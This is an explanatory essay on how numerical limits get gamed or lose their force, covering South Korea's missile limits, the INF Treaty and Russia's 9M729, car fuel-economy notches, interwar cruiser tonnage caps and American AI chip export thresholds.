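### South Korea's rising limit

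The United States also used range and payload to limit the missiles that its ally South Korea could build. In 1979 it offered South Korea help with missile technology, and in return South Korea accepted a maximum range of 180 kilometres and a maximum payload of 500 kilograms. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, explains that the United States wanted to prevent South Korea from building a nuclear force. The two countries loosened the limits four times before ending them.

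| Year | Range limit for ballistic missiles | Payload limit | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | American technical help |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joined the MTCR |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter ranges | North Korean attacks in 2010 |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
| 2020 | 800 km | None | South Korea won freedom to use solid fuel in space rockets |
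| 2021 | None | None | Summit between Presidents Moon and Biden |

The 2012 agreement included the trade-off between range and payload in its limit. Masterson (2020), in *South Korea Tests New Missile*, gives the three combinations it permitted. The last column below is a rough estimate of how far each missile would fly if its owner reloaded it with 500 kilograms. The estimate uses the same formula and exhaust speed as before and assumes that a missile's empty weight equals its maximum payload.

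| Maximum range | Maximum payload | Estimated range with 500 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 500 kg | 800 km |
| 500 km | 1,000 kg | 710 km |
| 300 km | 2,000 kg | 560 km |

NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* describes the permitted payload as inversely proportional to range, but these combinations are more generous. Under a strict inverse rule, a 500-kilometre missile could have carried only 800 kilograms and a 300-kilometre missile about 1,330. The schedule was still coherent, because South Korea could build missiles with heavy warheads for short distances but, on these estimates, could not make them exceed the 800-kilometre limit simply by fitting a 500-kilogram warhead. The guidelines are secret, so public accounts differ slightly, and Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, puts the middle step at 550 kilometres.

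The 2017 revision removed that protection. In March 2020 South Korea tested the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries about 2,000 kilograms for 800 kilometres. The same rough calculation gives it a range of about 1,100 kilometres with half that load, and about 1,330 with 500 kilograms. The Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) likewise judged that with half its payload it would be a medium-range missile, one that flies at least 1,000 kilometres. The 800-kilometre limit remained in force for another year, but it restricted much less without the payload limit, because a missile could comply with a heavy payload and fly farther with a lighter one.

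The purpose of the range limit had changed by then. In 2012, South Korean officials wanted to reach targets throughout North Korea, and Kyunghyang Shinmun, a Seoul newspaper, reported that 800 kilometres was the distance from Busan, in the far south, to the North's northeastern corner. South Korea had first asked for 1,000 kilometres. Because the two governments now based the limit on the targets South Korea wanted to hit, every North Korean advance became a reason to raise it.

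South Korea also had a substitute in cruise missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk, nobody enforced a range limit on them, and by 2012 the country had one that could fly 1,500 kilometres with a limited payload.

The loosening did some diplomatic damage, though probably not much. North Korea declared in 2012 that the United States had "discarded its mask" of opposing missile proliferation. Davenport's *South Korea Extends Missile Range* also quotes the missile expert Michael Elleman, who called the damage to the MTCR "troublesome" but warned against overestimating it. South Korea could build longer-range missiles without breaking the MTCR's rules, which concern exports.

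South Korea still has no nuclear weapons, as Washington originally wanted. The missile limits may have helped, but the country had ended its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s, before the limits existed, and the American alliance probably mattered more. Its conventional missiles have become far more powerful since the limits ended. *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 South Korea tested a weapon designed to glide and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. President Lee Jae Myung watched the test and inspected the Hyunmoo-5, a missile whose warhead reportedly weighs about eight tonnes, sixteen times the original payload limit.

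## The INF Treaty's ban on a band of missile ranges

The missile export guideline left its members free to build missiles for themselves, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy missiles they already had. President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on December 8, 1987. It forbade both countries to have any ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, anywhere in the world, with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

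The band came out of a crisis in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of NATO's European members but not the United States. European leaders worried that the United States would not risk its own cities to defend theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. Of the missile types planned, Soviet leaders most feared the Pershing II, which they thought could hit Moscow within minutes. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, notes that its range was really 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

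Reagan proposed a total ban in 1981, but as late as October 1986 Gorbachev wanted to remove the missiles only from Europe, with each country keeping about 100 warheads elsewhere. China objected to an agreement that would leave Soviet missiles in Asia. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban and proposed extending it to shorter-range missiles.

### Two definitions of range

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) bans the missiles of the time by name and later ones by range. For a new ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, range means the greatest distance its owner has tested it to. For a new cruise missile, which flies on wings, it means the farthest the missile could fly before running out of fuel.

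The definitions differ because a test flight reveals more about a ballistic missile's range than about a cruise missile's. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so the other side can measure a test from a distance. A cruise missile can turn and circle, so a single flight shows little about how far it could have gone. Under these definitions, a country could decide how its ballistic missiles counted by choosing how far to fly them. It could not do this with cruise missiles, but the other side could only estimate their range.

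At the lower edge of the banned band, a ballistic missile that could fly 600 kilometres stayed legal if nobody tested it to 500. Russia tested its Iskander ballistic missile to less than that. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, thinks it can almost certainly fly farther, especially with a light nuclear warhead. The US Army also designed to the limit, setting the range of a planned ballistic missile, the PrSM, at 499 kilometres.

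At the upper limit of the banned range, a single test beyond 5,500 kilometres made a missile intercontinental and so exempt from the INF Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts how American senators noticed this in 1988. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators, confirmed that even one test beyond the limit would exempt a missile, however many shorter flights followed. The State Department then amended his answer, saying that the missile might still fall under the ban if the long test used a different configuration, such as a single light warhead instead of several. The department did not say whether the Soviets agreed.

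Russia later tested the kind of missile the senators had worried about. In May 2012 the RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres, 300 more than the treaty's upper limit of 5,500. Its next two tests covered only about 2,050 kilometres, and the last reportedly carried a new payload. Russia called the RS-26 an intercontinental missile, and the United States never declared it a violation.

In November 2024, five years after the treaty ended, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, Lewis (2025) puts its range with several warheads at around 3,500 kilometres and cites an American statement that Russia based it on the RS-26. If the treaty had still been in force, the Oreshnik might have been legal under Glitman's first answer but illegal under the amended one.

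### Destruction, inspection and the Oka

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by the June 1, 1991, deadline. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) gives the numbers by type.

| Missile | Owner | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 |
| SS-23 (Oka) | Soviet Union | 239 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 155 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 80 |
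| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | 443 |
| Pershing II | United States | 234 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 |

Crews burned the missiles, blew them up or cut them apart while inspectors from the other country watched. Each country could first remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems for reuse, so the treaty did not require either to give up any warheads.

Inspections this intrusive were new to the superpowers' nuclear agreements. Each country could make short-notice visits to listed sites, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10, for a total of 185 over thirteen years. Monitors also stood permanently outside one factory in each country, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still assembled a legal long-range missile with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20, so even with the permitted number at zero, inspectors had to tell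 banned missiles from similar ones outside the band. The right to inspect ended on May 31, 2001, although the ban had no end date.

The Oka was the treaty's most disputed entry. The Soviet Union declared the missile's range as 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the band. American officials maintained that it could fly more than 500 kilometres, and Chekov concedes that upgrades could have extended its range. The treaty banned the Oka by name, so the definition of range never applied to it.

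Some Russian experts believe that Gorbachev traded the Oka for an American promise not to build a new missile of similar range, but Washington recognised no such promise. In May 1989 Gorbachev complained to Secretary of State James Baker that the United States still planned to deploy a 450-kilometre missile in Europe. Baker's assistant, Rozanne Ridgway, replied that the Americans had given up only missiles of the Oka's range, which she put at more than 500 kilometres. President George H. W. Bush's administration cancelled the missile a year later, after the Berlin Wall fell.

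Naming the Oka in the treaty legally settled the question of its range but caused resentment. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, generally supported the treaty but condemned the Oka's inclusion. Decades later, Russian critics still cited the Oka as proof that the treaty had been unfair.

### What stayed legal

The American BGM-109G was a Tomahawk cruise missile launched from a truck. The treaty banned it but let the US Navy keep firing Tomahawks from ships and submarines. It also allowed missiles carried by aircraft. Chekov reports that in January 1991 the United States had about 350 nuclear cruise missiles for use at sea and 1,700 for its bombers, compared with 146 and 800 for the Soviet Union. The ban on ground-launched missiles restricted the Soviet Union more, because it depended more on them.

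From the start, both sides could substitute missiles that the treaty did not ban. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed at the 1988 Senate hearings that the Soviets could aim their intercontinental missiles at Europe instead. The United States had already assigned 400 submarine-launched missiles to European targets. The treaty therefore did not end the Soviet ability to destroy Paris with a missile, but it did remove the missiles that had made Europeans fear a nuclear war confined to their continent and Soviet leaders fear a surprise attack.

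Other countries also remained free to build missiles in the band, though few could when the treaty took effect. By 2017, according to Anderson and Nelson, six states had ballistic missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and six had longer-range ones within the band. China had four types of the longer-range kind, including one that American analysts nicknamed the "Guam killer" after the US island territory it could reach.

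Russia complained about this first. In 2005 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, spoke to American officials about leaving the treaty. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin listed North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries that had such missiles. That October Russia and the United States jointly invited the rest of the world to give them up too, but no country with an interest in such missiles agreed.

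### The dispute over the 9M729

The treaty let both countries test sea- and air-launched missiles on land, because firing a new missile from a ship is expensive. The launcher had to be fixed in place, used only for tests and visibly different from a launcher for ground-based missiles. The American account of how Russia used this exception comes from *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a press statement that Coats's office issued in 2018.

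According to Coats, Russia began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as it could legally have done with a naval missile. Then it flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, as it could have done with a legal short-range missile. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a truck-mounted missile that it knew could fly well beyond the limit.

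This made the violation harder to recognise, but the 9M729 was still illegal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly. American officials saw tests from 2008 onwards and at first had no reason to rule out a naval missile. They told Congress of their concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in July 2014. By early 2017 Russia had deployed the missile.

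Until the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017, Russia denied that the missile existed. Russia then described it as an improved Iskander missile that had flown less than 480 kilometres in its longest test. In January 2019 Russia showed a canister for the missile to reporters and foreign military officers, though NATO's members stayed away. The 9M729 was slightly longer than an earlier missile, the 9M728, and Russian officials said the extra length held a bigger warhead and a new guidance system.

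Hoffmann used Russia's own dimensions to estimate the range:

1. Russia gave the extra length as 53 centimetres. Adding that to the likely length of the 9M728 makes the 9M729 about 6.73 metres long.
2. After subtracting space for the wings, air intake and structure, about 433 litres remain for fuel, enough for 407 kilograms of dense jet fuel.
3. At 800 kilometres per hour the engine probably burns about 188 kilograms an hour, so the missile can fly for 2.16 hours and cover about 1,728 kilometres.

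The rate of fuel use is the least certain of these figures, because it is based on the assumption that the engine runs at 60% of full thrust. Even at full thrust the whole way, though, the missile would cover more than 1,000 kilometres. To stay under 500 kilometres on Hoffmann's assumptions, it would have to carry less than a third of the fuel that appears to fit.

A better reason for doubt is that the method also gives the 9M728 a range far above 500 kilometres, and the United States never called that missile a violation. Either Russia had a second illegal missile or the estimates are too high. If both estimates are too high by the same proportion, and the 9M729's extra length holds fuel, reducing them until the 9M728 just complied would still leave the 9M729 with a range of about 650 kilometres. Russia's explanation of the extra length therefore matters a good deal, but Russia has offered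 no evidence for it.

The war in Ukraine has since produced more direct evidence. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing Ukrainian officials, that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine more than twenty times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but the claim agrees with the American account and with Hoffmann's estimate, so the missile almost certainly violated the treaty.

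### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of three violations. The weakest charge concerned the target missiles used to test American missile defences. The United States built these targets from old rocket motors, and one type, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. The treaty expressly allowed such rockets for research under certain conditions, and none of them had carried a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials had reportedly answered this charge in 2001, before the United States confronted Russia, though Anderson and Nelson write that Russia's accusations emerged only afterwards.

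Armed drones were a harder case. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons. An armed drone with a range in the banned band fits that description fairly well. American officials replied that drones, unlike missiles, return from their missions. The distinction is sensible, and the negotiators would probably have drawn it if asked in 1987, but it does not appear in the treaty's text.

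Russia's strongest charge was about launchers. In 2016 an American missile defence site in Romania began operating with a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships. Russia argued that the site could fire Tomahawks too. The United States answered that the version in Romania lacked the necessary software and equipment, and that the treaty covered only launchers that had held or fired a *ground-launched* cruise missile. This definition was somewhat circular, since a missile became ground-launched by being fired from such a launcher, and it gave Russia no way to check the software.

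In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk missile from a land-based Mk-41 launcher in California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said this launcher differed from the ones in Romania. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, though not that the Romanian site had broken the treaty.

In December 2018 an American official, Andrea Thompson, said that Russia could comply by scrapping the 9M729 missile or its launcher, or by changing the system to reduce its range, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Russia Must Scrap Or Modify Novator Missile System* (2018). By the time the two countries met in Geneva in January 2019, the United States would accept only destruction. Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly beyond the limit, if the United States demonstrated that the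 launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Thompson replied that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could travel, which is true of any cruise missile. The two countries had eventually agreed to measure the yields of each other's nuclear tests from close by, but they never agreed on an equivalent for the 9M729.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The United States and Russia both suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it ended on August 2.

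### After the treaty

In 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles in the range band the treaty had banned. It already had several battalions of the 9M729, so the promise did little to limit that missile. On August 4, 2025, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium.

In December 2025 Lewis and colleagues used satellite images to identify the Oreshnik's likely base in Belarus, a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, reports that in September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said units of a brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus.

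The United States took a ground launcher for missiles in the band to an exercise in the Philippines in April 2024, and has rehearsed similar deployments in Denmark. In July 2024 it announced that it would begin temporarily deploying such missiles in Germany in 2026. Germany has also begun to seek missiles of its own. Tageblatt's *US-Raketen für Deutschland* (July 2026) describes German plans for American intermediate-range weapons, including the Typhon launcher, which Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called excellent news. Militarnyi's *Germany Invests €12 Billion in Its Own Cruise and Hypersonic Missiles* (August 2026) cites a Politico report on internal documents from the German defence ministry. Most of Europe's new missiles are not due until 2027 or later, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street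 Journal* report.

Hoffmann argues that Europe would be rearming even if the INF Treaty had survived, because the war in Ukraine has shown how useful missiles are and because Russia makes so many of them. He puts Russian production at about 1,000 ballistic missiles and 2,000 land-attack cruise missiles a year, compared with 100 to 300 cruise missiles in Europe outside Ukraine. Most of the Russian missiles have short ranges or are launched from aircraft, so the treaty would not have stopped Russia from building them. It would still have forbidden any American launcher in Germany for missiles in the banned range and, on the stricter reading, the deployment of the Oreshnik.

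### Cheating, China or a rigid text

The evidence that Russia cheated is strong, and NATO's foreign ministers jointly accepted it in December 2018. Most American officials blame the cheating for the treaty's collapse, but it does not explain why Russia wanted the missile, or why the United States gave up on the treaty instead of continuing to press Russia to comply. Defense Secretary James Mattis had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

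A broader ban would have made this kind of cheating much harder. If the treaty had also covered missiles launched from ships and aircraft, there would have been no exception for testing them on land, and the first long flight of the 9M729 would have been an obvious violation. But the United States would not have signed a treaty that broad. The Soviets had tried and failed early in the negotiations to include American aircraft and sea-launched cruise missiles.

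A ban on nuclear missiles only would have given Russia less reason to cheat, since it could have built conventional ones openly. But the ban would have been very hard to check. Coats described the 9M729 as able to carry either kind of warhead, and nobody can tell from a satellite picture which kind a missile is carrying.

Chekov, who teaches at a Moscow university run by the Russian foreign ministry, argues that the main reason for the American withdrawal was China. He has some good evidence. Trump named China as well as Russia when he announced the decision, and his national security adviser, John Bolton, said the decision could change only if both countries eliminated their missiles in the banned range. American commanders in the Pacific had been complaining about the treaty for years. But General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in 2017 that the military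 could meet all its current requirements without breaking the treaty, because missiles for hitting targets at those ranges did not have to be based on land.

Leaving the treaty probably appealed to Washington because of China, and Russia's 9M729 missile gave it a legal reason and the support of its allies. The growth of missile forces in Asia had also been one of Russia's earliest reasons for wanting to leave, so including China would have removed a motive on both sides. But China had built much of its missile force around the weapons that the treaty banned, and by 2007 it had no reason to give them up, because the United States and Russia had none left to give up in return.

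A ban limited to Europe might have lasted longer. Gorbachev's 1986 proposal would have let the Soviet Union keep some missiles in Asia and the United States keep some at home, and a later agreement could have raised those numbers as China's forces grew. But the ban would have been weaker in other ways, because Soviet crews could have driven the mobile SS-20s back west in a crisis, and the factories that made them would have stayed open. It also would not have satisfied Russia if, as Coats believed, Russia wanted the 9M729 mainly for European targets.

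Anderson and Nelson put more weight on the treaty's design. It had no regular review conference, and it set a permanent ban but only temporary inspections. The commission that handled complaints did not meet between 2003 and 2016, a period that covers most of the 9M729's tests. The text had no provisions for armed drones or for launchers that could fire several kinds of missile, because few people had thought about either in 1987.

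This criticism is fair about the inspections. If monitors had still been visiting Russian missile factories after 2001, Russia would have had to hide the 9M729 from them as well as from satellites, though the monitors could visit only listed sites. The criticism is less convincing about the rest. Either country could call a meeting of the commission at any time, and the treaty allowed amendments. The United States waited until 2016 to use the commission, three years after it first raised the 9M729 with Moscow.

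More precise wording could have settled the arguments about drones and launchers. The treaty could have exempted aircraft that return and required visible differences between launchers, as other arms control agreements had done. Neither change would have dealt with the 9M729 or China. If the treaty had expired unless both countries renewed it, as many arms agreements do, it would have been more flexible but might well have ended sooner. With a twenty-year term, it would have come up for renewal in 2008, a year after Putin publicly questioned whether Russia should stay in it.

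## How numerical limits are gamed and how they lose their effect

Most numerical limits lose their effect while everyone obeys them, unlike the INF Treaty, which Russia broke with its 9M729 missile. Such a limit can fail in at least eight ways, listed here roughly in the order they appear over its life.

| How the limit fails | Nuclear or missile example | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments set it where it does not bind | The 150-kiloton test limit | No |
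| People rush to finish before it takes effect | The large nuclear tests of 1974 to 1976 | No |
| Makers design up to it | The Iskander-E | No |
| A party misreports the quantity | The 9M729 | Yes |
| Effort moves to a substitute | Sea-launched cruise missiles | No |
| A party rereads the terms | American sales of large drones | Disputed |
| The parties raise it | South Korea's missile range | No |
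| The quantity stops tracking the harm | The 500-kilogram payload limit | No |

Of these failures, only misreporting always breaks the rule. Reinterpreting the terms breaks it if the new interpretation is wrong, but the party that wants the new interpretation often decides whether it is right. Even perfect inspections would therefore do little to prevent most of these failures. The last one, proxy drift, can happen through changes in technology even if nobody tries to evade the rule.

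### Why products gather at a cut-off

Designing to the limit means building a product to fall just on the permitted side of a number. It is common because a sharp cut-off makes a tiny change in the product worth a lot of money. Suppose a firm gains a fixed sum *B* by getting a product across the line, and each unit of change costs *c*. The firm will move every product within *B*/*c* units of the line across it and leave the rest unchanged. It will stop as soon as a product is across, because going further costs more and gains nothing, so the products it moves pile up just past the line.

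Economists call such a cut-off a notch, and the American "gas guzzler" tax has several. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon is not taxed, while one rated at 22.4 is taxed $1,000, although it burns only about 20 more gallons of fuel over 100,000 miles. The tax rises in steps to $7,700 for cars rated below 12.5. The fuel-economy labels on new cars have milder notches because they round to whole numbers, so 29.4 becomes 29 but 29.5 becomes 30.

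Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found more cars with fuel-economy ratings just above these cut-offs than just below them. If makers ignored the cut-offs, a car would be about as likely to land on either side. The study concluded that makers were adjusting ratings precisely enough to qualify for better treatment. They can do this without falsifying test results, since a slightly lighter part can be enough to gain a tenth of a mile per gallon.

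Japan provides a better test because its cut-offs moved. Under Japanese rules, a car's fuel-economy target falls in steps as its weight rises. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used government data on all new vehicles sold from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into groups 10 kilograms wide and fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the thresholds to estimate how many cars would have been at each threshold without the steps. The table gives their results for five thresholds between 2001 and 2008.

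| Threshold | Target below and above it (km per litre) | Cars at the threshold, compared with the estimate | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 and 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 and 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 times | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

The ratio at 2,020 kilograms is so high partly because few cars would otherwise have weighed that much. The largest number of extra cars, 285, was at 1,520 kilograms.

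In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with different thresholds, and the clusters moved to them. The rule is the only likely explanation. Ito and Sallee estimate that makers added weight to about 10% of vehicles, by an average of 110 kilograms. The true figure may be higher, because their method assumes that no maker moved a car by more than one step. The extra weight made the cars burn more fuel, although the rule was meant to reduce fuel use. It also made them more dangerous to other people on the road, at a cost they roughly estimate to be $1 billion a year.

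### The 10,000-ton cruiser

Warship designers responded to a limit in much the same way between the world wars. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of their battle fleets. They set no total for cruisers, the smaller, faster ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade. They agreed only that a cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

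The limit was well above the usual size of a cruiser. Most of Britain's wartime cruisers displaced about 4,000 or 5,000 tons and had 6-inch guns, and the newest American class displaced about 7,000. But Britain had just built a few cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns and wanted to keep them. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. A navy that built smaller cruisers had to expect them to meet larger ones, so the maximum became the standard. The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but some of the competition moved to cruisers.

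Designers could not easily fit heavy guns, high speed and good armour within the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. The Americans were so careful about weight that their first treaty cruisers came out about 900 tons under the limit. Italy's Zara class and Japan's Takao class exceeded it by more than 1,000 tons. Some of the excess may have been unintended at first, because builders could not predict a ship's weight exactly, but both governments kept declaring 10,000 tons. Germany later accepted the same limit in an agreement with Britain, then built the *Admiral Hipper* at about 14,000 tons.

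The treaty required each government to report the tonnage of its new ships but gave the others no right to check. In 1936 an explosion damaged the *Gorizia*, one of the Zara class, and it docked at Gibraltar. The British could see there that it was well over the limit, but they did not protest.

The United States relied on a reinterpretation of the treaty, which allowed it to convert two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The finished ships, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, displaced about 36,000 tons. American officials justified the excess by citing another clause, which let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines, and continued to list the carriers at 33,000 tons.

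A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, dealt with the cruiser race. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their total cruiser tonnage, with a separate allowance for ships whose guns did not exceed 6.1 inches. Japan then designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, in mountings that could be replaced with 8-inch ones. Japan replaced them in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed.

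The London treaty also exempted small warships of up to 600 tons. Japan built torpedo boats just below that size and gave them the weapons of a much larger vessel, which made them top-heavy. In March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm, killing about 100 of its crew. The Japanese navy had to rebuild many of its other ships because they had the same problem.

The later treaties contained clauses that let the limits rise. The 1930 treaty allowed a party to exceed its tonnage if a country outside the agreement was building ships that threatened its security, and the other parties could then increase theirs in proportion. A 1936 treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 if Japan had not accepted it by April 1937, which Japan did not do. In June 1938 Britain, France and the United States also raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons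 to 45,000, because Japan would not say how large its new ones were. Japan was then building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons.

These clauses were sensible, since Britain and the United States would otherwise have had to break the agreement or accept smaller ships than Japan's. But they also allowed a country outside the agreement to end the restraint of all its members.

### American limits on AI chips

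American limits on chip exports have failed in most of the same ways in four years. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the country's export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It feared that China would use them to train AI models for its armed forces.

The rule applied only to chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). This speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips working together.

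Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had a chip called the A100 that was just over the limit on processing performance and exactly at the limit on link speed. It needed to get below only one of these limits. Within weeks it was offering China the A800, which had the same processing performance and a slower link. The H800 was a similarly modified version of its newer chip, the H100.

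| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | General sale |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | To fit the 2022 limits |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | General sale |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | To fit the 2022 limits |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | To fit the 2023 limits |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | General sale; eligible for China from 2026 |

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips below the limits could be nearly as good for training AI models as chips above them. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided further evidence in December 2024, when it released a model, trained on 2,048 H800s, that competed with leading American ones.

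In October 2023 the bureau dropped link speed from the rule but kept the performance threshold of 4,800, which was now enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of 1,600 or more was now restricted if its density reached 5.92. Without the density limit, a company could have cut a powerful design in half and sold customers twice as many chips. For example, a chip of 400 square millimetres with a performance of 2,400 is far below 4,800, but its density is 6, so it is restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* said the density limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds". For many chips a little below these limits, sellers had to notify the government, which could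 then demand a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification rule began for chips of its density. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia raised it back to 900 gigabytes per second. The rule did not limit memory speed either, and the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could. Memory speed matters most when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to keep fetching parts of the model. As companies devoted more of their computing to running models, processing performance became a poorer guide to how useful a chip was.

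Even so, the 2023 limits had an effect. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them, which is good evidence that they mattered to the company. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a Chinese company needed many more chips to train the same model.

The next changes came more from government decisions than from engineering. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government.

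The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second still needed a licence, but officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming it should be refused. The bureau evidently chose the numbers to fit existing products. It named the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X, whose performance is about 20,900.

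The rule allowed an exporter to send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, and required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The testing was an improvement on relying on the maker's specifications.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That argument is fair if the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, because Nvidia was by then selling faster chips at home. It is weaker if the aim is to keep China's armed forces from having dangerous models, because the H200 remains just as useful for training such models after a better chip comes out.

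In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was requiring its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received limited deliveries in August but had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland. In November, Betz reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them (*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about the future of the two governments' arrangement.

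Chinese companies that could not legally buy a chip could also rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security described Chinese use of foreign data centres in 2023 but did not restrict it for another three years.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one large site into several small ones. It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including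 Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

Operators will probably cluster just below the new limit too. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, is already advising operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A numerical limit can last much longer if nobody is able to reach it. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, and about a dozen countries have similar limits.

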